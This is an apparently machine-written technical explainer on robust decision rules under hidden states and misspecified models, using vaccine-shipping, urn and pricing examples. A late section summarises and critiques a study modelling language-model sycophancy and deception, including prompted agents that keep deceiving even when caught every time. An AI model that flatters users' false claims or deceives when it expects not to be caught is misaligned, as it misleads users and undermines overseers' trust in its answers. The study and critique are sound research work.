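# Robust decision rules for agents that cannot check their objectives against their world models

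## The decision problem and three ways its inputs can fail

A decision rule is a method for choosing among actions when the results depend partly on facts outside the agent's control. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard rule, maximising expected utility, needs two inputs. The world model describes how states, actions and observations are probabilistically related, and the objective ranks the possible results. Robust decision rules are alternatives for agents whose inputs may be wrong. Statisticians, economists and control engineers have worked on them for decades, and they also matter for AI safety. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a pizza delivery drone with a harmless goal. If the drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will leave the pizza among moving cars.

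### States, acts and expected utility

Suppose an agent holds a shipment of vaccine that may have warmed up and spoiled on the road, and the agent has no way to test it. The agent can ship the whole lot to the clinics, ship part of it and replace the rest, or replace everything with fresh stock, which certainly works but arrives late.

Decision theorists break such a problem into standard parts, which Chu and Halpern define formally in *Great Expectations. Part II*. A state is one way the world might be, in every respect that matters to the choice. Here the two states are potent and spoiled. A consequence is what the agent ends up with. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. A utility function assigns a number to each consequence.

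| Act | Utility if potent | Utility if spoiled | Expected utility if the probability of spoilage is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Split | 75 | 20 | 69.5 |
| Replace | 40 | 40 | 40 |

These numbers measure the agent's preferences among gambles, not money or doses. A utility of 40 means that the agent is indifferent between that consequence and a lottery with a 40% chance of the consequence with utility 100 and a 60% chance of the one with utility 0. The numbers therefore already reflect any dislike the agent has of gambling with people's health.

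The last column also needs a probability for each state. The agent's best guess, its nominal model, puts the probability of spoilage at 0.1. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, with each state weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a(s)), summed over all states s.

The expected utility of ship is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. For split it is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 20 = 69.5, and replace yields 40 in either state. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore ships.

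The usual defence of ranking acts by this average, rather than by some other summary, is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine states for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. An agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if it meets four conditions: it can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, small changes in probability never reverse a preference abruptly, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage derived them as well in 1954. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) explains that anyone who accepts Savage's axioms ought to act as if they held a single, well-defined belief.

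An agent that chooses once needs only a probability for each state. For an agent that acts over many steps, Levine divides the world model into two parts. The first gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and the second gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the present hidden state. At every step the agent projects this belief forward using the second part, then revises it by Bayes's rule when the new observation arrives. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities of actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected utility. With a perfect test for the vaccine, for instance, the agent could ship a potent lot and replace a spoiled one, and this policy would have an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 ×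 40 = 94.

These inputs can fail in three ways. The agent may be unable to observe the state. Its class of models may leave out the actual process. And its objective may depend on something nobody ever observes, so no evidence confirms that the agent met it.

### A hidden state: known odds and ignorance

A hidden state does little damage by itself. The agent that cannot test its vaccine expects 90 instead of 94, a loss of 4, provided that 0.1 is right. The trouble is that 0.1 may be wrong, and the calculation is the same whether the figure comes from a thousand logged journeys or somebody made it up this morning to fill in a form.

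Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn that isolates the problem. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in a proportion the bettor does not know. The bettor chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV, on the color of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
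| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Both choices look sensible, because the preferred bet in each pair has known odds (30 in 90 for the first, 60 in 90 for the second). But no set of probabilities is consistent with both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, preferring I to II requires r > b, while preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. The contradiction remains whatever the size of the prize. The pattern also violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two acts must not depend on states where both pay the same. The two bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn, so a person who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

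An agent with a single prior represents everything it believes before seeing any evidence with one probability distribution. Given this urn, it has no reason to favour black over yellow, so it assigns a third to each colour, just as it would if somebody had counted 30 balls of each. It is indifferent between I and II and between III and IV for either urn, and would pay nothing to exchange one urn for the other. A more careful agent could spread its probability over the 61 possible mixtures of black and yellow. That prior distinguishes the two urns, which would matter if the agent could watch some draws before betting. For one bet, however, expected utility depends only on the average over the mixtures, which is again a third for each colour.

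The ignorance about black and yellow is Knightian uncertainty, in which the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921, though he thought that someone ignorant of the proportions in a similar urn would have to bet as though the colours were equally likely. An agent facing such uncertainty may still be clear about its own opinions. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in a passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that declining to name a number can be a "very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one.

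Levi also supplied the usual formal remedy, the credal set. This is a closed convex set of probability distributions that stands for what the agent believes. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set includes its own boundary. For the urn it consists of every distribution (1/3, x, 2/3 − x), with x anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Each bet then has a range of expected values:

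- Bet I is worth exactly $33.33, and bet II anything from $0 to $66.67.
- Bet III is worth anything from $33.33 to $100, and bet IV exactly $66.67.

A person who compares the bottoms of the ranges prefers I to II and IV to III, as Ellsberg's subjects did. The single prior keeps only the midpoints, where each pair ties. The comparison depends on the whole set of priors, not just an interval for each colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that listing black and yellow separately as "0 to 2/3" omits that the two always add up to 2/3, which fixes bet IV's chance of winning at 2/3. The worst case is taken over probabilities, not over payoffs. All four bets have a worst payoff of $0, so a person who looked only at worst payoffs would be indifferent between them.

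Ellsberg collected his answers informally, some of them from leading theorists. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, while Savage, at least when Ellsberg last asked him, wished to stand by choices that violated them. Many experiments have since found the same pattern, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a few in which it was less common than is often assumed. Theorists also disagree about whether the pattern is rational. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that people bring along a habit from ordinary life, where anyone who offers a bet probably has an edge, and that an agent with precise probabilities and the same suspicion would choose the same way. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with them that existing theories fail to justify the choices as rational responses to ambiguity, and proposes that a rational agent should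 aim at robustness rather than at avoiding ambiguity. Whether or not people ought to prefer the urn with known contents, an agent that keeps one averaged number per colour has discarded the information it would need to treat the urns differently.

### A model class that leaves out the truth

The urn is still an easy case, because the agent knows that one of the 61 mixtures is correct. Formenti, using a classification by Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, calls this ambiguity. The agent has a set of models and assumes that the right one is in the set, but does not know which it is. Risk is the simpler condition of having one fully specified model. Misspecification is the possibility that the right model is not in the set. For example, somebody may have added a few green balls to the urn, or may be choosing the ball by hand.

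Realizability is the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, trace its use in formal decision problems to the statistician Abraham Wald. They doubt that it often holds, because models are simplifications by design. A class of models is misspecified if none of them matches the true process, however many models it contains.

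Suppose the vaccine agent's model gives every shipment the same fixed chance of spoiling, independently of the others, but the cooling unit at one depot fails in hot weeks. A fixed chance can't describe this, so every model in the class is wrong, and so is every credal set made from them if the agent treats it as a list of possible truths. More records will improve the agent's estimate of the yearly average spoilage rate, which is a poor guide to a shipment that left that depot in a heatwave. According to Formenti, an agent facing ambiguity expects further information to concentrate its beliefs on some member of the set, while an agent facing misspecification does not.

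To guard against errors outside its class, an agent needs some way of stating how far a rival distribution lies from the nominal model. The most common measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is zero only when two distributions are equal:

KL(r‖s) = Σ r(z) × log( r(z) / s(z) ), summed over all states z.

Levine interprets it as the average extra surprise of an observer who believes s when the truth is r. With natural logarithms, a spoilage probability of 0.3 lies about 0.15 from the nominal 0.1, and a probability of 0.5 lies about 0.51 from it. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping 0.5 and 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.37. If the nominal model gives some event a probability of zero, every distribution that allows the event is infinitely far away, so an agent that considers only alternatives at a finite distance will never prepare for that event.

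### An objective that nobody can check

A person betting on a draw from Ellsberg's urn may not know the odds, but once the ball is drawn, everyone can see its colour and tell who won. For some objectives, there is never a point at which anyone can see whether the agent succeeded.

Levine describes two ways to specify an agent's objective. The first is a utility function over complete histories, including hidden states. The second is a goal distribution, which assigns higher probabilities to observations the agent should want more and amounts to a utility function that depends on observations alone. An agent can always use its own records to score itself on the second kind of objective, but it may have no way to score itself on the first.

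The vaccine agent has an objective of the first kind. Its 100 stands for people protected from disease, which depends on potency. Suppose the clinics report only how many doses they gave, and the disease is so rare that an unprotected town looks much like a protected one for years. Then the reports after shipping are the same whether the agent earned 100 or 0. Potency is a latent variable here, meaning a quantity that affects what the agent observes but that the agent does not observe directly. Its effect on those observations is too small and too late to help the agent.

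An agent can instead be scored on a proxy objective, a measurable objective that usually, but not always, agrees with the intended one. Levine's example is a content recommender whose makers intend it to benefit users but measure its success by the time users spend on the platform. Material that leaves people angry or addicted then scores well because it holds their attention. If the vaccine agent were scored on doses delivered on time, shipping would get the full score in both states. The 0.1 would no longer affect the decision, and the agent would ship even a lot that it was certain had spoiled.

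An uncheckable objective also makes the other failures harder to repair. If nobody measures potency, nobody has records of spoilage either. The agent must then derive its 0.1 from indirect signs such as temperature logs, using a model that has never been checked against actual spoilage.

### When shipping stops being safe

If the probability of spoilage is q, shipping is worth 100 − 100q, splitting is worth 75 − 55q, and replacing is worth 40. Shipping is best until q reaches 5/9, or about 0.56. Splitting is best in the narrow range from there to 7/11, or about 0.64, and replacing is best above that. The agent's estimate of 0.1 can therefore be quite far off without changing which act is best. If the true figure is 0.2 or 0.3, the agent was overconfident but still chose the best act. The rule is also not at fault because one lot in ten would turn out worthless, since the utilities already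 account for how bad that is.

Shipping becomes unsafe when the agent has no grounds to exclude values above 0.56. The heatwave is such a case if most lots from that depot spoil in hot weeks. If q is 0.9, shipping is worth 10 and replacing is worth 40, but the agent still uses 0.1 and expects 90 from shipping. If no report ever distinguishes a potent lot from a spoiled one, the agent will keep expecting 90 from each later shipment.

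Comparing the remedies also requires the concept of regret, which is how much less an act or policy earns than the best one available in the same circumstances. If the vaccine has spoiled, the best option was to replace it, which earns 40, so shipping has a regret of 40 and splitting has a regret of 20.

The proposed rules change different parts of the calculation, and they do not all lead to the same choice about the vaccine. Maxmin expected utility picks the act whose lowest expected utility over a credal set is highest. An agent that uses a penalised worst case also considers distributions outside its set of models, but discounts them according to their distance from the nominal model or models. Minimax regret picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. Robust planning over time extends worst-case choice to multi-step tasks, where each action changes the states the agent will face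 later. In infra-Bayesian learning, a hypothesis may specify some features of the world and leave the rest open, so the agent can have a true hypothesis without a complete true model. A bounded-rational agent starts from a base policy thought to be acceptable and departs from it only to a limited extent to gain utility. An agent can also take the worst case over objectives by keeping every utility function that the evidence leaves open and picking the policy that does best under the least favourable of them.

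## What happens when an agent learns with a wrong model

Nobody tests the vaccine lots from the faulty depot, so the agent never learns that they have spoiled. If the clinics tested every lot and sent back the results, the agent would usually find the true model, provided its class of models included it. Otherwise, the agent would grow more confident in a wrong model as the results came in.

### Why more records do not help

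Suppose 30% of lots spoil, but the agent considers only two rates, 10% and 50%, which it thinks equally likely at first. If 30 of the first 100 lots spoil, Bayes's rule puts the odds at about 1,260 to 1 in favour of 50%. If 60 of the first 200 spoil, the odds rise to about 1.6 million to 1. The extra records have made the agent nearly certain of a rate that is much too high.

The posterior concentrates on the rate of 0.5 because that rate has the smaller KL divergence from the truth. Each result multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5 by the ratio of its probability under 0.5 to its probability under 0.1. On average, the logarithm of the odds grows by KL(truth‖0.1) − KL(truth‖0.5), which is roughly 0.07 per lot. The statistician Robert Berk analysed this behaviour in 1966 for observers who only watch. Bayes's rule compares the models in the class only with one another, so the posterior does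 not show that all of them fit badly.

The vaccine agent still chooses the best act despite its wrong model, because shipping is best at any spoilage rate below 5/9. For other agents, a wrong model leads to worse choices, especially when those choices determine what the agent observes.

### The loop between policy and belief

An agent's policy produces data. Bayes's rule moves the agent's belief towards the models that fit those data best, and the belief then determines which policy looks best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, worked out where this loop can come to rest. Their definition covers games with several players, but for a single agent that receives no signal before acting it begins with a weighted divergence:

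K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × KL( Q(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x) ), summed over all actions x.

Here σ(x) is the probability that the policy σ picks action x, Q(·|x) is the true distribution of that action's results, and Q_θ(·|x) is the distribution under model θ. Let Θ(σ) be the set of models that make K(σ, θ) as small as possible. The policy σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over models such that:

- μ gives positive probability only to models in Θ(σ), and
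- every action that σ uses has the highest expected payoff under μ.

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the agent's belief must be correct. In a self-confirming equilibrium, an idea that Formenti traces to game theory of the 1980s and 1990s, the belief must match the feedback that the agent's own play generates, but may be wrong about anything else. A Berk-Nash belief may fail to match even the agent's own data, as long as no other belief in the class fits them better. Because the formula weights each action by how often the agent takes it, errors about actions the agent never takes add nothing to the divergence.

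Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that every game in their framework has at least one, provided players may randomise. Neither theorem implies that behaviour will converge.

### An agent that never finds the better action

Action A succeeds with probability 0.8 and gives a reward of 1 when it does, so its expected reward is 0.8 per try. Action B succeeds with probability 0.4 and gives a reward of 1.5, so its expected reward is 0.6. The agent knows the rewards but assumes that both actions succeed with the same unknown probability θ. It therefore values A at θ and B at 1.5θ, so B looks better for every θ above zero.

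So the agent chooses B. It sees B succeed four times in ten and settles on θ = 0.4, where the weighted divergence is zero. It expects 0.6 per try from B, and that is what it gets. It expects only 0.4 from A, which would have yielded 0.8, but it never tries A and so never sees the error. Its regret is 0.2 per try, so its total regret reaches 200 after a thousand tries and keeps growing without limit.

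Always choosing B is the only equilibrium. An agent that always chose A would see it succeed eight times in ten and settle on θ = 0.8. It would then value A correctly at 0.8 but B at 1.2, so it would switch to B. Mixing the two is not an equilibrium either, because if the agent takes A in a share s of its tries, the best-fitting estimate is 0.8s + 0.4(1 − s), and the agent still values B 50% more than A.

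Exploration, the usual remedy for an agent stuck on a poor action, does not free this one. Suppose it must take A in a tenth of its tries. Its estimate of the success rate rises to 0.44, so it values A at 0.44 and B at 0.66, and it still chooses B whenever it can. After a thousand tries it has taken A about 100 times and seen about 80 successes, where its model predicts 44. A statistician who kept separate records for the two actions would reject the model, since the gap is more than seven standard deviations. The agent pools the results because it has no hypothesis under which the actions' success rates differ. Esponda and Pouzo point out that persistent experimentation can correct beliefs that are wrong for lack of feedback, but need not correct beliefs that are wrong because of the model class. A remedy has to change what the agent can believe, for instance by letting it learn with sets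 of probabilities.

An agent with a wrong model can still choose the right action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker faces a tax whose marginal rate rises with income but believes the marginal rate is constant. The optimal effort depends on the expected marginal rate. If the worker fits a straight line with a free intercept to the tax bills, the slope equals the true expected marginal rate at the chosen effort, so the effort is optimal even though the model is wrong about the tax schedule. If the worker instead fits a line through zero, the worker mistakes the average rate for the marginal one and works too much.

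A Berk-Nash equilibrium describes a policy that stays put. For behaviour that may keep changing, Esponda and Pouzo later introduced a broader concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability, which Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply to language models. It uses an operator on sets of actions:

Γ(S) = all actions that are best under some belief over Θ(σ), for some policy σ that uses only actions in S.

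An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a set S that is contained in Γ(S). Every action in such a set is a best response to something the agent could have learned by acting within the set. To find all the rationalizable actions, one starts with the full set of actions and applies Γ repeatedly, discarding the actions it excludes. In the example, Γ({A, B}) = {B}, so the first round eliminates A.

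A theorem makes the concept useful. If a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the models that best fit its own record, and its actions become optimal given those beliefs, then with probability one every action it keeps returning to is rationalizable. However, an action can be rationalizable without a given learner ever settling on it.

### When beliefs cycle instead of settling

Some learners have no single action to settle on. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist that can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist assumes sales equal a − b × price. The values a = 42 and b = 4 would fit perfectly, but it considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and b from 3 to 3.5.

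If the monopolist always charges 2, its best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which implies revenue of 100 at a price of 10. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line implies more revenue at 2. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices, charging 2 with probability 35/36, and its best-fitting line implies equal revenue from both. Yaw Nyarko had already shown in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong demand model can cycle forever.

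Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out when this happens to an agent that uses Thompson sampling. In each period such an agent draws one model at random from its posterior, takes the action that is best under that model, and updates on the result. With two actions and two models, what matters is which model fits the results of each action better, as measured by KL divergence. If both models favour the same action, the agent simply repeats it, and its belief normally settles on the better-fitting model. If they favour different actions, Dai and colleagues find three regimes:

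- Self-confirming: the results of each model's favoured action support that model. The belief settles on one of the two, and early luck decides which.
- Uniform dominance: the results of both actions support the same model, and the belief settles on it.
- Self-defeating: the results of each model's favoured action support its rival. The belief never settles.

Their main example is a firm that misjudges how strongly customers react to price. Average sales are really 15 − 2 × price, but the firm assumes that raising the price by one unit reduces sales by one. It considers two models, 12 − price and 8 − price, under which the best prices are 6 and 4.

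| Price | Sales if 12 − price | Sales if 8 − price | Actual average sales | Actual average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 28 |

When the firm charges 6, actual sales are closer to the prediction of the model 8 − price, under which 4 is the better price. When it charges 4, they are closer to the prediction of 12 − price, under which 6 is the better price. In this example the two effects are equally strong, so in the long run the firm charges each price half the time and earns 23 per period on average, 5 less than if it always charged 4. Demand never changes, though an outsider might take the changing prices for a response to a changing market.

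If the firm overestimates how strongly customers react to price, the self-defeating regime cannot arise. Suppose actual sales are 7.5 − 0.5 × price and the firm keeps the same two models. At a price of 6, sales are 4.5, which is closer to the prediction of 12 − price. At a price of 4, they are 5.5, which is closer to the prediction of 8 − price. The firm therefore settles permanently on one price, earning 27 per period if it is 6 and 22 if it is 4.

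In the self-defeating regime, the agent's belief keeps changing, but the share of time it spends at each level of confidence settles. Dai and colleagues prove that this long-run distribution is the same whatever the starting belief, as long as the agent doesn't rule out either model in advance. Regret then grows in proportion to time, because the agent never stops taking the worse action.

How far this carries over to other learners depends on the model class and the decision rule. If the firm in the table considered every intercept instead of only 12 and 8, and always charged the best price under its current belief, it could settle on 10 − price. It would then charge 5, sell the 5 units it expected to sell, and earn 25. This equilibrium is stable, but the firm could earn 28 by charging 4. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) draws a similar distinction between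 stable and unstable equilibria for a society that learns about productivity from observed outcomes. The society's beliefs almost surely converge to a locally stable equilibrium, and each such equilibrium is reached with positive probability, while small disturbances push beliefs away from the unstable ones.

With more than two models, each model's favoured action pushes the belief in some average direction. The agent can keep giving weight to every model only if some mixture of these pushes cancels out. Otherwise it comes to neglect some models, and the same analysis applies to those that remain. Even when the pushes cancel, the balance may be unstable. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the directions are random and symmetric around zero, the chance that m models can balance is 2^(1−m), which is one in two for two models and one in 512 for ten. Large classes of models should therefore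 usually shrink, though the agent may keep cycling among the few that remain. Dai and colleagues' conditions for stability with many models are sufficient but not necessary, so some cases remain unclassified.

### A wrong model of approval

Xu and colleagues use the same theory to explain sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users who are wrong. In their account, the agent either agrees with a user's mistake or corrects it, and the user then approves or doesn't. Approval is a proxy for the intended objective, a truthful answer. The probability of approval is p_S for agreement and p_H for correction. The agent assumes that these probabilities are θ and 1 − θ for a single number θ, so it cannot represent users who like both responses or neither.

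If the agent agrees in a share π of its answers, its best-fitting estimate is

θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H).

The agent agrees when θ* is above 0.5 and corrects when θ* is below 0.5. Suppose that agreement wins approval 60% of the time and correction 90%. An agent that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, expects corrections to win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects estimates θ at 0.1 and keeps correcting. Both policies are equilibria, although correction wins approval much more often.

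| Approval rates | Agent with one parameter | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement above 0.5, correction below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Correction above 0.5, agreement below | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above 0.5 | Either habit can persist | Takes the better rewarded |
| Both below 0.5 | Alternates | Takes the better rewarded |

Honesty is the only rationalizable action if correction wins approval more than half the time and agreement less than half. That region covers a quarter of all possible pairs of rates, compared with half for an agent that knows both rates. Xu and colleagues report no equilibrium when both rates are below 0.5, but they count only policies that always take the same action. With rates of 0.2 for agreement and 0.4 for correction, agreeing a quarter of the time gives θ* = 0.5, which makes the agent indifferent between the two actions, so this policy is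 a mixed equilibrium. Applying the theory to hallucination (confident false statements) changes only the labels, so it does not provide separate support for the account.

In a second model, an agent chooses between honesty, which yields 10, and deception, which yields 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent is caught. The agent prefers deception if it thinks its chance of getting caught is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45. Its estimate of that chance must stay within a fixed interval, and after trying deception it settles on the point in the interval closest to the true rate. If the interval runs from 0 to 0.1, an agent that gets caught every time still estimates the risk at 0.1, expects 80 from deception, and keeps deceiving.

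### What the experiments on language models show

Xu and colleagues tested both accounts on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini-2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They call these six model families, though the models come from four developers. They put the last ten actions and rewards into the prompt and treated the model's response to that history as its updated belief. They did not train any of the models during the experiments.

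In the sycophancy experiment, a user stated something false, such as "the earth is flat", and the model had to either agree or correct the user. The model's instructions were to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues varied the approval rate for each answer over a grid of 100 combinations and did ten runs of 50 steps for each combination. They measured how often the model agreed in the last fifth of a run and how often it switched between the two answers.

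The results broadly match the table. When only correction had a high approval rate, the median rate of agreement was near zero for all six models. When only agreement had a high approval rate, the models almost always agreed. Runs varied widely when both approval rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

The deception experiment used the payoffs above and eleven true risks of getting caught, from 0 to 1. Three prompts described an overconfident, a pessimistic and a conflicted agent. Six models were each run ten times per setting, for a total of 1,980 runs. The overconfident agents deceived nearly 100% of the time even as the risk approached certainty, and the pessimistic agents almost never deceived, even at zero risk. The conflicted agents deceived less as the risk rose, but often still deceived some of the time when it was above 0.45.

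Xu and colleagues conclude from this that an agent's prior beliefs, not the size of its rewards, determine whether it is safe, and that the data definitively rule out standard equilibrium models. The experiments do not support such strong conclusions.

The deception prompts supplied the beliefs they were meant to test. The overconfident agent's prompt put the risk below 10% and told the agent to "rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that follows this prompt will keep deceiving whether or not it has any internal limit on what it can believe. The pessimistic agent's prompt also made safety the agent's highest priority, which changes its objective as well as its belief. For the conflicted agent, the theory counts both actions as rationalizable, so almost any rate of deception would have been compatible with the theory.

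The sycophancy experiment is better, because its prompt does not dictate a belief about what users like. But an agent with a correct model class could produce much the same pattern. Such an agent might estimate the two approval rates separately, start each estimate at 0.5, remember only ten steps, and always take the action that looks better. If both true rates are high, its current action looks better than 0.5, so it tends to stay with it. If both are low, its current action soon looks worse than 0.5, so it switches. For the same reason, it is honest when only correction is well rewarded and agrees when only agreement is. The thresholds at 0.5 would then come from a short memory and a lack of exploration, not from an inability to tell approval from accuracy. Xu and colleagues compare their results with those of an agent that already knows both rates, but no agent could learn the rates reliably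 from ten outcomes.

A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the model how likely a correction is to win approval, after a history in which it has only agreed and has won approval every time. An agent with one parameter should answer close to zero, while an agent with separate estimates should still answer about 0.5. Xu and colleagues recorded only actions, so their data show that the models behave roughly as the theory predicts, but not that they hold the beliefs the theory uses to explain that behaviour. The theory also concerns what happens as evidence accumulates without limit, and a ten-step history is too short to test that. Because the experiment involved no training, it also cannot show whether training with human feedback creates such beliefs.

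Xu and colleagues propose to make agents safe by restricting what they can believe, and call this a necessary condition for robust alignment. Yet their own sycophancy theorem shows that the right approval rates also make honesty the only rationalizable action, without changing the agent's beliefs, though they consider this approach brittle. Restricting beliefs is fragile too. An agent that cannot put its risk of getting caught below 0.9 stays honest when successful deception has a payoff of 100, because honesty has the higher expected payoff whenever the risk is above 0.45. If the payoff for successful deception were 2,000 and the other payoffs stayed the same, that threshold would rise to about 0.95, and an agent that put the risk at 0.9 would expect 110 from deception and 10 from honesty.

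## Choosing by the worst case over a set of probabilities

An agent whose designer restricts what it can believe still acts on one probability distribution at a time. An agent that follows a worst-case rule considers many distributions and scores each act by the one under which that act does worst.

### Wald's maximin

The oldest rule of this kind needs no probabilities. Abraham Wald, who set it out for statistics in 1950, scored each act by its lowest utility in any state and chose the act with the highest score:

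maximise, over acts a, the minimum of u(a(s)) over all states s.

For the vaccine, the lowest utilities are 0 for shipping, 20 for splitting and 40 for replacing, so the agent replaces. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, explain that Wald thought of the problem as a game in which an opponent sees the agent's act and then picks the state that hurts most. (Statisticians usually write the rule in terms of losses and call it minimax, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

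Watson and Holmes criticize Wald's maximin for "extreme pessimism", because the imaginary opponent picks the worst state whatever the evidence suggests. The criticism is fair, since an agent that follows the rule replaces the vaccine even if only one lot in a million spoils. Suppose better packaging raised the utility of shipping a spoiled lot from 0 to 39. The agent would still replace the vaccine, giving up 60 if it is potent to gain 1 if it is not. That makes sense against a saboteur who sees the plan before acting, but whether a cooling unit fails doesn't depend on the agent's plan.

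Wald's own theory is less crude than this example. His "states" could be probability distributions, and each act was scored by its expected loss under each distribution. This is close to the rule economists later adopted.

### Taking the worst case over probabilities instead

Maxmin expected utility scores an act by its lowest expected utility over a credal set C:

V(a) = min over p in C of E_p[u(a)].

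Chu and Halpern describe this rule as a hybrid of expected utility and maximin. The agent calculates an act's expected utility under each distribution, then judges the act by the lowest of these values.

Suppose the agent's credal set contains every spoilage probability from 0.05 to 0.7.

| Act | Expected utility at 0.05 | Expected utility at 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 95 | 30 | 30 |
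| Split | 72.25 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Replace | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The agent replaces. Shipping and splitting both get worse as spoilage becomes more likely, so the agent chooses as if it knew the probability was 0.7, the upper end of the set, and the lower end makes no difference. If the upper end were below 5/9, the agent would ship.

The wide set from 0.05 to 0.7 is about the standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) for someone who has tested four lots and found one spoiled. If they had tested forty and found ten spoiled, the interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.40. Shipping would then be worth at least 59.8 and splitting at least 52.9, so the agent would ship. The proportion of spoiled lots is the same in both cases, but the larger sample rules out the probabilities that made shipping look dangerous. Better packaging matters again. With the set from 0.05 to 0.7, it would make shipping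 worth at least 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 39 = 57.3, well above 40.

So the charge of extreme pessimism applies to maxmin expected utility only if the set of probabilities is larger than the evidence justifies. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 1, the rule reduces to Wald's maximin.

A second reply to the charge uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that if the agent may randomise among a finite number of acts, the maxmin choice is also the best response to some single distribution in the credal set. A critic who thinks the choice is irrational must therefore explain what is wrong with that distribution, which the critic may already have accepted as a reasonable opinion.

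The worst distribution can change from act to act, so the agent still differs from an expected utility maximiser with a pessimistic prior. In Ellsberg's urn, it scores a bet on black as though there were no black balls and a bet on yellow as though there were no yellow ones, but the urn can't lack both colours.

### What the axioms justify

The usual argument for the rule is a theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved first in a working paper, and which appeared in a journal in 1989. The theorem is about an agent that can also mix acts. A mixture of two acts gives, in each state, a lottery with known odds between their consequences. A constant act gives the same consequence in every state. The axioms are these:

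- Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f's consequence is at least as good as g's in every state, the agent likes f at least as much as g.
- Certainty independence: mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
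- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent among all acts.

An agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of probability distributions, for some utility function. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Adding the sixth axiom makes the set unique too.

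Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the independence axiom of expected utility with a new, weaker axiom, certainty independence, because full independence does not account for hedging. Under full independence, mixing two acts with any third act preserves their order. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) points out that full independence leads back to a single prior, a result of Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann.

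In the urn example, a maxmin agent can hedge by mixing bets. Neither a bet on black nor a bet on yellow guarantees any winnings, so the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two bets it holds. Provided nobody can rearrange the urn after seeing the coin, the chance of winning is half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever the urn contains. The mixture therefore has an expected value of $33.33, and the agent prefers it to either bet alone. This preference violates full independence, which requires an agent that is indifferent between black and yellow to remain indifferent after each is mixed half and half with yellow. The first mixture is the coin bet, and the second is just the bet on yellow. Gilboa and Schmeidler think independence is safe for mixtures with constant acts because a constant act pays the same in every state and so cannot offset another bet's losses.

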